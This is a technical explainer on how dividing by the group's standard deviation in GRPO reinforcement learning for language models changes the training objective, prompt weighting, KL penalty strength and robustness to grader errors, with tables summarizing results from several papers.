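| Pass rate | Right answer | Wrong answer | Prompt weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +9.95 | −0.10 | 10 |
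| 0.1 | +3.00 | −0.33 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3.00 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | +0.10 | −9.95 | 10 |

Because ∇p is small on very hard and very easy prompts, the table doesn't imply that GRPO trains mostly on them. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* writes the update from one group as σ times a contrast, the average of ∇ log π over the right answers minus its average over the wrong ones. Without the division, the factor is σ² instead. If the contrast is about the same size on every prompt, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 gets 25 times the update of one with a pass rate of 0.01 with centring alone, and five times with GRPO. The division therefore reduces the difference in update size, but medium prompts still get the larger updates.

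### What GRPO maximizes instead

Davis and Recht describe a family of training objectives of the form "average of h(p) over all prompts", where h is an increasing function. The gradient for one prompt is then h′(p) × ∇p, so the slope of h is the prompt's weight. The slope is 1 for the average of p and 1/p for the average of log p. The function with slope 1/√(p(1 − p)) is 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO approximately maximizes the average of arcsin √p. Rejection sampling, which trains only on correct answers, comes close to the log p objective. It matches that objective exactly if the policy keeps answering each question until it has a fixed number of correct answers.

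Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) derive the same arcsine in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*. They point out that it describes training that uses each batch of answers for only one update, so clipping never takes effect.

Statisticians have long used the arcsine, the quantity being maximized here, for proportions because it makes sampling noise nearly constant. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) applies this property to pass rates. If you estimate a pass rate p from n answers, the noise in the estimate depends on p, but the estimate of arcsin √p has a variance of about 1/(4n) at nearly any pass rate. Equal steps in arcsin √p are therefore about equally easy to detect in a sample, and going from 1% to 4%, from 50% to 60% or from 96% to 99% counts as roughly the same gain.

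Dividing scores by the group's standard deviation can change which of two policies is better. The table compares policies A and B on one medium and one very hard prompt, and policies C and D on one medium and one easy prompt.

| Policy | Pass rates | Average p | Average 2 arcsin √p | Average log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 and 0.01 | 0.305 | 0.99 | −2.56 |
| B | 0.50 and 0.08 | 0.290 | 1.07 | −1.61 |
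| C | 0.60 and 0.90 | 0.750 | 2.14 | −0.31 |
| D | 0.50 and 0.99 | 0.745 | 2.26 | −0.35 |

A has a higher average pass rate than B, and C has a higher one than D. The arcsine ranks B above A because B made progress on the hard prompt, and D above C because D almost never fails on the easy one. The logarithm also ranks B above A, but it keeps C above D because its slope is steep only near zero.

### Groups of eight are not large

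The weight of 10 at a pass rate of 1% is right only if the group's standard deviation is close to its true value, 0.0995, which never happens with eight answers. Most groups on such a prompt contain no correct answers and have no effect. In nearly all the others, exactly one of the eight answers is correct, which gives a standard deviation of 0.33.

Both Davis and Recht and Okonkwo and colleagues give exact formulas for finite groups. As the pass rate approaches zero, the weight approaches √(G − 1), where G is the group size, instead of growing without limit. These are the weights that result:

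| Answers per prompt | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.86 | 2.33 | 2.61 |
| 16 | 1.93 | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| Very many | 2.00 | 3.33 | 10.05 |

With eight answers, progress on the hardest of these prompts counts 1.4 times as much as progress on the medium one, not five times. With two or three answers there is no distortion, because all mixed groups of the same size have the same standard deviation. A mixed group of two always has one right answer, and in a group of three, one right answer gives the same standard deviation as two. For correctness checks, the division therefore changes the objective only when there are four or more answers.

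Most implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that increasing this constant also moves the objective back toward the average pass rate.

On a realistic mix of problems, dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to very hard and very easy problems. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* uses Big-Math, a set of 215,608 math problems with the share of 64 attempts that the model Llama-3.1-8B got right on each. In the large-group limit, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, they receive 14.3% without it and 17.0% with it.

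### When the choice of objective matters

With only one prompt, the averages of p, arcsin √p and log p rise and fall together. Davis and Recht add that even with many prompts, a sufficiently expressive model has the same optimum under all three: answering every prompt correctly with probability 1. They compare the debate over GRPO's scaling to the debate over logistic and hinge loss, two standard losses for training classifiers, which give the same result on cleanly separable data.

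A policy can't always maximize its pass rate on every prompt at once. Suppose one method solves the first of two prompts 90% of the time and never solves the second, while another solves the second 50% of the time and never solves the first. A policy that can tell the prompts apart uses the right method for each and reaches pass rates of 0.9 and 0.5, whatever the objective. A weaker policy that can't tell them apart uses the first method with the same probability q on both prompts, and the second method otherwise. Its pass rates are 0.9q and 0.5(1 − q), so the best q depends on the objective.

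| Objective | Best q | First prompt | Second prompt | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average p | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Average arcsin √p | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Average log p | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Maximizing the arcsine or the logarithm keeps some success on the second prompt, but it lowers the average, slightly for the arcsine and a lot for the logarithm. The arcsine row, however, applies to very large groups. With groups of eight, the weight on the second prompt never gets high enough to offset its lower success rate, so the best q for GRPO is 1 again.

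Limited training time has a similar effect to limited capacity. Most runs stop long before every pass rate reaches 1, and the weights influence which prompts have improved by then. Davis and Recht think it's hard to predict how much this matters when there are many prompts.

### A different penalty for each prompt

Many versions of GRPO also penalize drift from a reference model, and there the division has a second effect. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that it acts like a change in the strength of that penalty. If β is the nominal strength, then for a fixed σ

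reward/σ − β × drift = (1/σ) × (reward − βσ × drift)

so the policy trades reward against drift as if the penalty were βσ. At a pass rate of 0.5, σ is 0.5 and the penalty has half its nominal strength. At 0.01 or 0.99 it has a tenth. A developer who sets one β for the whole run is in effect setting a different one for each prompt, and it changes whenever the pass rate does.

Dividing by the standard deviation σ changes the best policy a lot because that policy depends exponentially on the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no division, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With the division, the multiplier is e^(1/(βσ)). If β = 1, a much stronger penalty than usual but one that keeps the numbers readable, the multiplier without the division is 2.7 on every prompt. With the division, it is 7.4 if the pass rate used to compute σ is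 0.5, 28 if it is 0.1, and about 23,000 if it is 0.01.

Mroueh follows this over many rounds. In each round, the policy from the previous round supplies σ, and the new policy is the best one for the resulting objective. The pass rate then obeys

new odds = reference odds × e^(1/(βσ)), with σ = √(p(1 − p) + ε)

where p is the previous round's pass rate and ε is a small constant that keeps σ above zero. A pass rate that this rule maps to itself is a fixed point. Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above the reference model's pass rate, as long as that pass rate is neither 0 nor 1. If the sequence settles, the policy has therefore improved.

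With β = 1 and a reference pass rate of 0.20, for example, the pass rate goes to 0.75, then 0.72, then 0.70, and settles at 0.68. Without the division, it would go to 0.40 and stay there. That is still an improvement over 0.20, so the result doesn't show that progress requires the division. Since σ is practically never above 0.5, the division almost always at least halves the effective penalty, and a developer could get part of the same gain by choosing a smaller β.

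The pass rate doesn't have to converge. Mroueh proves convergence only for starting points near a fixed point, and only if β is large enough relative to the slope of the rule there. In one of his examples, with β = 5 and a reference pass rate of 0.001, the pass rate rises to 0.35, falls to 0.0015, then rises to 0.14. When success is rare, σ is tiny and the penalty has almost no effect, so the policy moves far from the reference. This raises σ, which restores the penalty, and the next round undoes most of the gain.

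The theory also makes strong assumptions. It ignores clipping, uses the true pass rate instead of an estimate from a small group, and assumes that each round finds the best of all possible policies. Mroueh tested it by training a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K with β = 0.1, and the average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. At that β, the rule multiplies the odds by at least e^20, about 500 million, so it predicts near-certain success on any prompt that the reference model solves even once in a million tries. Part of the shortfall may come from prompts that the model practically never solved, whose success rates barely moved, as the theory predicts. The rest presumably arises because a short run of gradient steps is far from exact maximization. Some prompts' success rates climbed quickly to 1 and others oscillated, which does resemble the rule's behavior.

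Vojnovic and Yun get a slightly different resting point because they analyze the penalty as GRPO actually computes it. Once the policy has settled, the penalty has the same gradient as the reverse KL divergence, which measures drift by averaging over the reference model's answers. In the example with β = 1 and a reference pass rate of 0.20, their formula for large groups gives 0.67 instead of 0.68. They also show that when there are two possible answers, the settled probability of the better one is at least 1/(1 + β²). At β = 0.04, which they cite as the default in a popular training library, that probability is at least 99.8%, so the reference model would have little effect on the outcome.

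### With two answers, a score becomes a comparison

The smallest possible group has two answers. Their average is (r₁ + r₂)/2, so the centred rewards are +(r₁ − r₂)/2 and −(r₁ − r₂)/2. The standard deviation is |r₁ − r₂|/2. Dividing one by the other leaves

A₁ = sign(r₁ − r₂), A₂ = −A₁

When a group has two answers, standardizing their scores gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, or both 0 if they tie. The update then depends only on the order of the scores, so 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same update as 0 and 1.

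When a group has two answers, dividing by the standard deviation preserves which answer scored higher but discards the size of the gap. Finer scores lose information this way, but a correctness check doesn't, because two different scores can only be 1 and 0. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO with two answers has the same reward term, up to constants, as Nash learning from human feedback, a method designed for pairwise preferences that doesn't use scores. The policy learns to maximize its chance of beating an answer from its previous version.

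Dividing by the standard deviation can make training favor answers that win more often over answers with a higher average score. Suppose a cautious style of answer always scores 0.6 on a rubric, while a bold style scores 0.65 in 60% of cases and 0.1 in the other 40%. The bold style averages only 0.43, but it wins 60% of pairs with one answer of each style. Training favors the cautious style when scores are only centred, but adding the division makes it favor the bold style, so the average score falls from 0.6 toward 0.43 during training.

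Larger groups keep some information about the relative distances between scores, so an answer scored far from the others still stands out, though graded scores remain open to milder versions of the same problem. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also runs into the two-answer limit, while studying rewards that include a bonus for differing from the other answers in the group. Two answers are equally different from each other, so an added bonus cancels in r₁ − r₂. Dividing by the standard deviation then leaves only the sign of that difference, which can't restore the bonus.

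### Is the extra weight a bias?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call the effect of the division a "question-level difficulty bias". Questions that the model almost always answers correctly or almost always answers incorrectly get more weight than they would in the gradient of the expected reward. They say that reinforcement learning has long divided advantages by a standard deviation, but usually by one computed over all prompts in a training batch. This batch scaling changes the size of the whole update without changing the relative weight of each prompt. Their derivation of the policy gradient does not include a separate divisor for each question, so they remove it and call the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right".

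This is correct as a statement about the average pass rate, but the paper's experiment doesn't show that the bias does much harm. Dr. GRPO also removes a term that divides each answer's contribution by its length and so softens the penalty on long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without both terms. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers at similar accuracy, and the length term is the obvious explanation. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also dropped both terms, in 80-step runs on GSM8K with a model of about a billion parameters. Accuracy was 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for the standard method, a difference no larger than the spread between runs.

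Calling this a bias also assumes that the average pass rate is the right goal. Many developers care about Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds, because users can try several times. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the gradient of Pass@K for a prompt is the gradient of its pass rate p multiplied by K(1 − p)^(K−1), which puts almost all the weight on hard prompts. They also analyze the training of Kimi 1.5, whose developers sampled prompts in proportion to 1 − p. Combining this sampling with GRPO is equivalent to maximizing arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)). The second term is largest at p = 0.5 and rewards the policy for keeping some variety in its answers.

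The weights on a small gain in pass rate show how these goals differ. Only the ratios within a row matter.

| Objective | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, large groups | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| GRPO with sampling by 1 − p | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Average log p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Pass@8 | 3.8 | 0.06 | Almost 0 |

GRPO is the only one of these that gives an easy prompt more weight than a medium one. The argument that hard prompts deserve extra weight doesn't justify this. The extra weight on easy prompts needs a separate argument, for instance that the developer wants a system that almost never fails on routine questions. Someone who wants extra weight on both hard and easy prompts could be happy with the arcsine.

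Some evidence suggests that the extra weight helps with hard prompts, as its defenders intend. In the simulated run on Big-Math difficulties, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. However, each of the 6,000 simulated prompts had its own parameter, so improving on one never made another worse. Dividing by a standard deviation of at most 0.5 also at least doubles every update, so part of the difference may come from larger steps.

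Developers can favor hard prompts more directly by sampling them more often. Okonkwo and colleagues show that any rule for choosing prompts changes the objective in the same way as weighting the advantages. Their rule tracks each prompt's pass rate and gradually shifts toward harder prompts. On a Qwen math model with 1.5 billion parameters, it raised the average over six benchmarks from 34.8 to 37.0 without generating more answers than GRPO. Some of that gain comes from avoiding groups with identical scores, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

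Ge and colleagues, who argue that the division helps optimization, describe a variant that draws each prompt with probability proportional to its estimated σ and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the estimates are good and the groups are large, the sampling probabilities cancel the weights introduced by the division, and the average update again points toward a higher average pass rate.

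## Why standardize within the group at all, and how much does it help?

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes what training maximizes, so it should bring some benefit to justify it. Several of the usual reasons for group standardization support only subtracting the average. Experiments that isolate the division mostly find little or no effect.

### Doing without a value model

GRPO became popular partly because it replaces PPO's value model with the group's average reward. Subtracting that average removes the need for a value model, whether or not the result is then divided by the group's standard deviation.

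Groups aren't strictly necessary. In the basic version of *REINFORCE++* (2025), each prompt in a batch gets a single answer, and the algorithm standardizes the rewards using the whole batch's mean and standard deviation. The drawback is that easy and hard prompts then share the same baseline. Another version samples four answers per prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a two-step scheme of this kind, which first subtracts the group's average from each reward and then standardizes the differences over the batch.

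### One step size for different scales

Multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies the gradient by 100. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that very large advantages make updates too aggressive and very small ones make updates vanish. Dividing by a standard deviation keeps the advantages in a similar range whatever the scale of the rewards.

This matters most when a batch mixes scales. Suppose four of eight answers to a math problem are right, on a scale of 0 or 1. Eight answers to a request for advice get rubric scores from 0 to 100, and four of them score 60 and four score 80. The better answers then get these advantages:

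| Method | Math | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Centring alone | +0.5 | +10 |
| Centring and batch scaling | +0.07 | +1.41 |
| Rubric divided by 100 in advance, then centring | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Group standardization | +1 | +1 |

With centring alone, the advice prompt outweighs the math problem by 20 to 1. Batch scaling shrinks both numbers without changing their ratio. Group standardization removes the imbalance by treating the two gaps as equal, whatever their size.

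With anchored rewards, the developer knows the scales of the correctness check and the rubric beforehand and can choose how much each counts relative to the other. For example, dividing the rubric score by 100 makes a 20-point gap count a fifth as much as the gap between right and wrong, and a different constant would change that ratio. A learned reward model has no fixed range, so its developer has to measure the spread of its scores before choosing a constant.

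The argument about step size is also weaker with AdamW, a common optimizer for language models. Ge and colleagues point out that AdamW is largely insensitive to multiplying all gradients by a constant, so a factor shared by all prompts matters little unless it changes during training. The remaining effect of standardizing is to change how much weight each prompt gets relative to the others.

The textbook adds that a standard deviation from a small minibatch is itself noisy, and GRPO's groups are smaller still.

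### Longer steps where the pass rate is flatter

Ge and colleagues give a reason for the division itself. A gradient describes the slope at one point, and a long step can leave the region where that slope is approximately right. If the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, a standard safe choice is to move by 1/L times the gradient. L is an upper bound on the curvature, so regions with less curvature allow longer steps.

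The policy with two possible answers shows how this depends on the pass rate. Its parameter θ is the log-odds of the right answer, and the pass rate p has slope p(1 − p). Raising θ by 1 changes the slope by 0.053 if the policy starts at p = 0.5, but by only 0.016 if it starts at p = 0.01.

For a simplified language model, Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of a prompt's pass rate is at most 4X²p(1 − p), where X is a constant that depends on the model. This might suggest dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), but the variance can grow in the course of a step. Within the distance that one update covers, they get the limit

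curvature ≤ 2.5 X²σ, with σ = √(p(1 − p))

The matching step size is 0.4/(X²σ). GRPO divides by σ, so it takes exactly this step if its learning rate is 0.4/X². For centring alone, the proof uses a step size of 1/X² on every prompt. Compared with that step, GRPO's is 0.8 times as long at a pass rate of 0.5, equally long at 0.2 or 0.8, and four times as long at 0.01.

From this, Ge and colleagues derive an upper limit on how large a prompt's gradient can remain after a given number of updates. On average, GRPO's limit equals the limit for centring alone multiplied by 2.5 times the average σ over all prompts and updates. GRPO's limit is therefore lower whenever that average is below 0.4. This condition is easy to satisfy because σ is zero for prompts that the policy always or never solves.

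A lower limit doesn't prove faster learning, since centring alone may do much better than its own limit. A small gradient doesn't prove success either, because the gradient also vanishes on prompts that the policy almost never solves.

The assumptions are strong. Each prompt has exactly one correct text, whereas a real check would accept many derivations of the same result. The policy computes its probabilities from fixed features, and training uses exact gradients and exact standard deviations. The gradients of different prompts must also be at right angles, so that training on one prompt has no effect on any other. This rules out both generalization from one problem to another and conflict between objectives, so the prompts' weights determine only how fast each one improves.

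Ge and colleagues checked parts of this on a real model. Across 1,000 pairs of questions, the model's internal representations had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.088, where 0 means a right angle. The gradients were also nearly at right angles early in training but overlapped more later. Estimated curvature had a correlation of 0.41 with reward variance at the same point in training, and almost none with variance at other points. This supports a moderate link between curvature and variance.

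### Gains in a small model, and none in a larger one

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on an easy and a hard part of GSM8K, with eight answers per prompt. They compared group scaling, which divides by the group's standard deviation, with batch scaling and with centring alone. The table shows final accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Test | Group scaling | Batch scaling | Centring alone |
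|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 95.1 ± 0.6 |
| GSM8K, hard | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 84.2 ± 1.5 |
| MATH, level 2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 | 55.7 ± 1.1 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

Most of the gaps are large compared with the variation between runs, but group scaling's lead over batch scaling on hard GSM8K problems is less than twice its standard error. All methods used the learning rate that worked best for centring alone, so better tuning doesn't explain group scaling's advantage.

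For the first 100 iterations, the three methods performed about the same. Many groups were all right or all wrong, and the rest had similar pass rates, so every method gave those remaining groups about equal weight. Between iterations 100 and 300 the pass rates spread out, and group scaling pulled ahead of centring alone by about 3 points on the easy problems and 7 on the hard ones. The gap then narrowed. C was below 1 even during the first 100 iterations, so a better guarantee wasn't enough to produce a visible gain.

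With a 7-billion-parameter model, the advantage disappeared in the better-replicated of two experiments. Training used 256 MATH problems from all five difficulty levels. Accuracy on those same problems, averaged over three late checkpoints and three runs, was 85.9% with group scaling, 85.4% with batch scaling and 86.1% with centring alone. The standard deviation between runs was 0.6 points, so these results are statistically indistinguishable. The variant that also samples prompts in proportion to their estimated σ reached 87.1%.

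The other experiment used harder MATH problems for training and AMC, a high-school competition, for testing. Group scaling finished about 2 points ahead of batch scaling and 6 ahead of centring alone. But each method had only one run and the test was small, and Ge and colleagues rely only on how the methods rank in the late checkpoints.

They attribute the tie to the 7B model's having solved 68% of its training problems at the outset, which left few prompts to learn from, all of similar difficulty. This is plausible, but the 1.5B and 7B experiments also differed in training data, batch size and learning rate, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of model size. An earlier abstract by Ge and colleagues covers only synthetic tasks and GSM8K, where the division helped.

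With eight answers and pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the standard deviation scales one prompt's advantages at most 1.5 times as much as another's. In the theory, curvature can vary without limit, so practical GRPO adapts to it only crudely. The gains at 1.5B could also come from the extra weight on hard prompts, which would help even if curvature were irrelevant. Since the same division sets both the step size and the prompt's weight, these experiments can't separate the two explanations.

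### Errors that cancel

Group standardization also protects against some mistakes by the checker. Suppose a judge is too generous and compresses the scale, so that each reward r in a group becomes ar + b, with a above zero. The average becomes a × mean + b and the standard deviation a × std. The advantage is then

(ar + b − a × mean − b) / (a × std) = (r − mean) / std

and both constants are gone. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, scores of 0.2 and 0.8 turn into 0.5 and 0.8, but the advantages don't change. Centring alone removes b and leaves the gap at half its proper size, so the division helps only with a. If a is the same for all prompts, AdamW would mostly absorb it anyway. The division is more useful when a varies from prompt to prompt, as it might if a judge used a narrower range of scores in one field than in another.

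This protection holds only if a is positive. If a is zero, every answer gets the same score, and standardizing can't recover the lost differences. If a is negative, the judge gives worse answers higher scores, and every advantage changes sign.

### Errors that don't cancel

A grading error on a single answer moves that answer relative to the others in its group. Suppose one of eight wrong answers to a hard problem passes by accident. Without the error, the group would have no effect. With it, the lucky answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, just as if the policy had found a rare correct solution. Centring alone would give the lucky answer +0.875. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore triples the effect of an isolated error on a hard prompt, while it only doubles the advantages in an evenly split group.

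Such errors happen easily. If 1% of answers are correct and the check also passes 5% of the wrong ones, only about one in six passing answers is correct.

Random errors can still average out over many groups. If every wrong answer to a prompt has the same chance of passing and every right answer has the same chance of failing, the average update on that prompt raises its true pass rate, as long as the two chances add up to less than 1. Errors that consistently favor one kind of answer, like the length bonus discussed earlier, don't average out.

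### Training on deliberately wrong test results

Plesner and colleagues measured how much errors hurt by deliberately corrupting unit test results. Their main policy, Qwen3 8B, wrote 16 answers to each of 374 basic Python problems, with three tests per problem. The reward was the share of tests passed, or −0.25 if the answer contained no properly marked code. During training, they reversed a chosen share of the test results, turning passes into fails and fails into passes. The final scores come from 90 other problems, with no test results reversed.

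In four sets of runs, 10% of the results were wrong on average, but the errors were distributed differently:

| What each error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct results) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all 16 answers | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all 16 answers | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test for one answer | 0.852 | 0.864 |

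Errors shared by the whole group barely reduce Qwen's performance, while errors on individual answers reduce it by 2 to 3 points. The evidence is thin because most rows have only two Qwen runs and the last three have a single GLM run.

The difference probably arises in groups where every answer is correct, which become common as the policy improves. Reversing all the scores in such a group leaves 16 equal scores, so the group produces no update. Reversing each score with 10% probability marks at least one correct answer wrong in 81% of these groups. If exactly one is marked wrong, its advantage is −3.87 with standardization, compared with −0.94 with centring alone.

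Reversing a whole group turns each reward r into 1 − r. Here a is −1, so standardizing doesn't cancel the error, and every advantage changes sign. If this happens to a share e of the groups, the average advantage is 1 − 2e times the correct one, so the policy still learns in the right direction until half the groups are reversed. The same is true with centring alone. The missing-code penalty stays at −0.25 when a group is reversed, which complicates the arithmetic for groups that contain answers with missing code.

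Plesner and colleagues tested this kind of error at rates up to 50%. Qwen's score, averaged over two late checkpoints, stayed within 1 point of the clean result of 0.890 at rates up to 20% and fell 2.0 points below it at 30%. The confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a real loss is possible. Peak scores fell by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. At 50%, the policy still peaked at 0.599, above its starting score of 0.487, probably because the penalty trained it to mark its code properly.

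Erasing the differences within a group seems to do less damage than reversing them. In one exploratory run, the errors left about half the groups with no differences between tested answers and reversed the differences in only 2.5% of groups. The peak score was 0.896, close to the clean average of 0.900.

Real judges make less benign errors. When Qwen3-4B predicted the test results instead of running the tests, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and ended at 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's final score was 0.869. Each result comes from one run.

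These experiments show that GRPO can learn from many shared errors, but not that standardizing is the reason, because none of them ran GRPO without the division.

### Group scaling, batch scaling or neither

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems, with 16 answers per prompt and rewards of 1 and −1, and used about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours on each design choice. For each run they fitted a curve of pass rate against computation, to estimate separately how fast the method learns and what pass rate it would eventually reach. Group scaling, batch scaling and centring without scaling performed similarly. They chose batch scaling because it was marginally better and, in their view, theoretically sound.

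*Magistral* (2025), a paper on the French company Mistral's reasoning models, similarly reports no significant difference between the three methods in test performance or in the growth of answer length. Mistral chose minibatch scaling because group scaling gives extra weight to easy and hard questions.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, did find differences. They trained the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard math problems, with eight answers per prompt. With the group's average subtracted in both cases, dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's. In a separate test of batch scaling, leaving out the division by the standard deviation made training more stable and effective on easy problems but hardly mattered on hard ones. They show these results as learning curves and don't report final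 differences in points.

| Comparison | Policy and training task | Group scaling against batch scaling | Group scaling against centring alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.1 to 2.6 points better | 2.1 to 4.2 points better |
| Ge and colleagues | 7B, MATH levels 3–5, one run | About 2 points better | About 6 points better |
| Ge and colleagues | 7B, MATH levels 1–5 | 0.5 points better, within noise | 0.2 points worse, within noise |
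| Khatri and colleagues | 8B, math | Similar, marginally worse | Similar |
| *Magistral* | Mistral model, reasoning | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Liu and colleagues | 4B and 8B, easy and hard math | Worse | Not reported |

According to Liu and colleagues, the trouble on easy problems arises because the standard deviation becomes tiny when nearly all answers are right, and dividing by it inflates the update. This explanation fits batch scaling better than group scaling. If 98% of the answers in a batch are right, the batch's standard deviation is 0.14, and dividing by it multiplies every advantage by about 7. A group of eight with mixed pass-or-fail results has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, so its multiplier can't exceed about 3. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the gains from group scaling on easy GSM8K problems.

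The comparison by Khatri and colleagues could also have missed a modest gain. Repeated runs of their final method gave an error margin of 0.02 for the highest achievable pass rate, so a 2-point difference between methods could easily go unnoticed. Their fitted curves leave out roughly the first 1,000 training steps. Ge and colleagues saw an advantage emerge between steps 100 and 300, and a similar one could disappear before the fitted curves begin.

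### How much of this is habit?

Developers already divided advantages by a standard deviation before GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* did this within each group, for scores from a learned reward model that had no fixed range. DeepSeek then kept the formula for correctness checks, although the range of their scores is known in advance.

A proof and consistent measurements of lower noise support subtracting the group's average. The evidence for dividing by the group's standard deviation is much weaker, consisting of a theorem about a simplified model and replicated gains in one small model. Experiments with larger models mostly found a tie or slightly favored batch scaling. The division probably became standard because it came with the algorithm. The evidence for batch scaling isn't strong either, since Khatri and colleagues and Mistral found little difference and chose it mainly on theoretical grounds.

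All the comparisons in the table use correctness checks, which limit the effect of the division. With 16 answers per prompt, it can multiply one mixed group's advantages by at most about twice as much as another's. Rubric scores have no such limit. If one group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 and another's have one of 0.2, the division multiplies the first group's advantages by 10 times as much as the second's. A tie on math problems is therefore weak evidence that the choice is harmless for rubrics.

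## When does standardizing distort graded scores and stated probabilities?

Suppose three answers to one prompt score 0, 0.5 and 1 on a rubric, and three answers to another prompt score 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Group standardization turns both sets into about −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The policy then gets an equally strong update from both prompts, even though the first set ranges from meeting none of the rubric to meeting all of it and the answers in the second are practically equal. Weng and colleagues use this example to explain why they don't divide by the standard deviation.

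Dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's scores erases the size of the differences between them. This loses no information with a correctness check, where two different scores are always exactly 1 apart, but it does with graded scores. It also loses information when a policy states probabilities and training scores them against what actually happened. In that case, besides adding noise, the division changes which probability the policy learns to state.

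### How a near-tie becomes a full-sized update

Suppose eight answers each deserve 0.6 on a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria, but the judge misreads one and credits it with an extra criterion, so it scores 0.7. Standardization gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, the same values they would get if it were the only correct solution of eight to a hard math problem. Centring alone would give the misread answer +0.09, about a thirtieth as much.

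Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe this with a simple model. The reward of an answer is

r = f + ε

where f is the answer's true quality and ε is random error with variance τ². The variance of the rewards in a group is then roughly Var(f) + τ². If the answers are nearly equal in quality, most of that variance is error, and dividing by the standard deviation blows the error up to full size.

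Dividing by a group's standard deviation does damage by changing how much that group counts in the batch. It doesn't make scores within the group noisier relative to the signal, because it multiplies the signal and the error by the same number. The table compares two groups with the same judge error of 0.05, about the error of a ten-criterion rubric when the judge repeats 95% of its verdicts. It measures each group's share of the batch by the variance of its advantages.

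| | Clear differences | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of true quality | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation of judge error | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Error's share of the group's variance | 1.5% | 86% |
| Group's share of the batch, centring alone | 98% | 2% |
| Group's share of the batch, standardized | 50% | 50% |

For the two groups together, error makes up 3% of the variance with centring alone and 44% with standardization.

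Li and colleagues conclude that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. Their model supports the second claim, but for reliable rewards it shows only that the division does little harm, not that it helps.

Random error averages out over many groups, but a consistent preference, such as the 0.05 bonus for the longest answer discussed earlier, does not. If eight answers are otherwise tied, centring turns that bonus into an advantage of +0.04, while standardization turns it into +2.65. As a policy improves and its answers become more alike, more groups are nearly tied, and the judge's slight preference for longer answers can account for most of the update.

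### A limit that the division removes

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, put a bound on how much a group can move the policy when training only centres the rewards. They study agents that act over several turns, for example by pushing boxes around a grid. The group's update is the average of each advantage times its ∇ log π, and a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

size of the update ≤ standard deviation of the rewards × C

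where C reflects the typical size of ∇ log π. If the rewards are ten times closer together, the limit is ten times lower, so near-ties fade out by themselves. Standardized advantages always have a standard deviation of 1, which leaves C as the limit however small the original differences were.

Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal-sized sets by the variance of their rewards and measured the gradients in each set. The gradient from the rewards grew steadily with the variance. Their objective also had a penalty for drifting from the reference model and a bonus for varied output, and the gradient from these two terms was about the same in all six sets. On prompts with almost no variance, some reward gradient remained, but it carried practically no useful signal.

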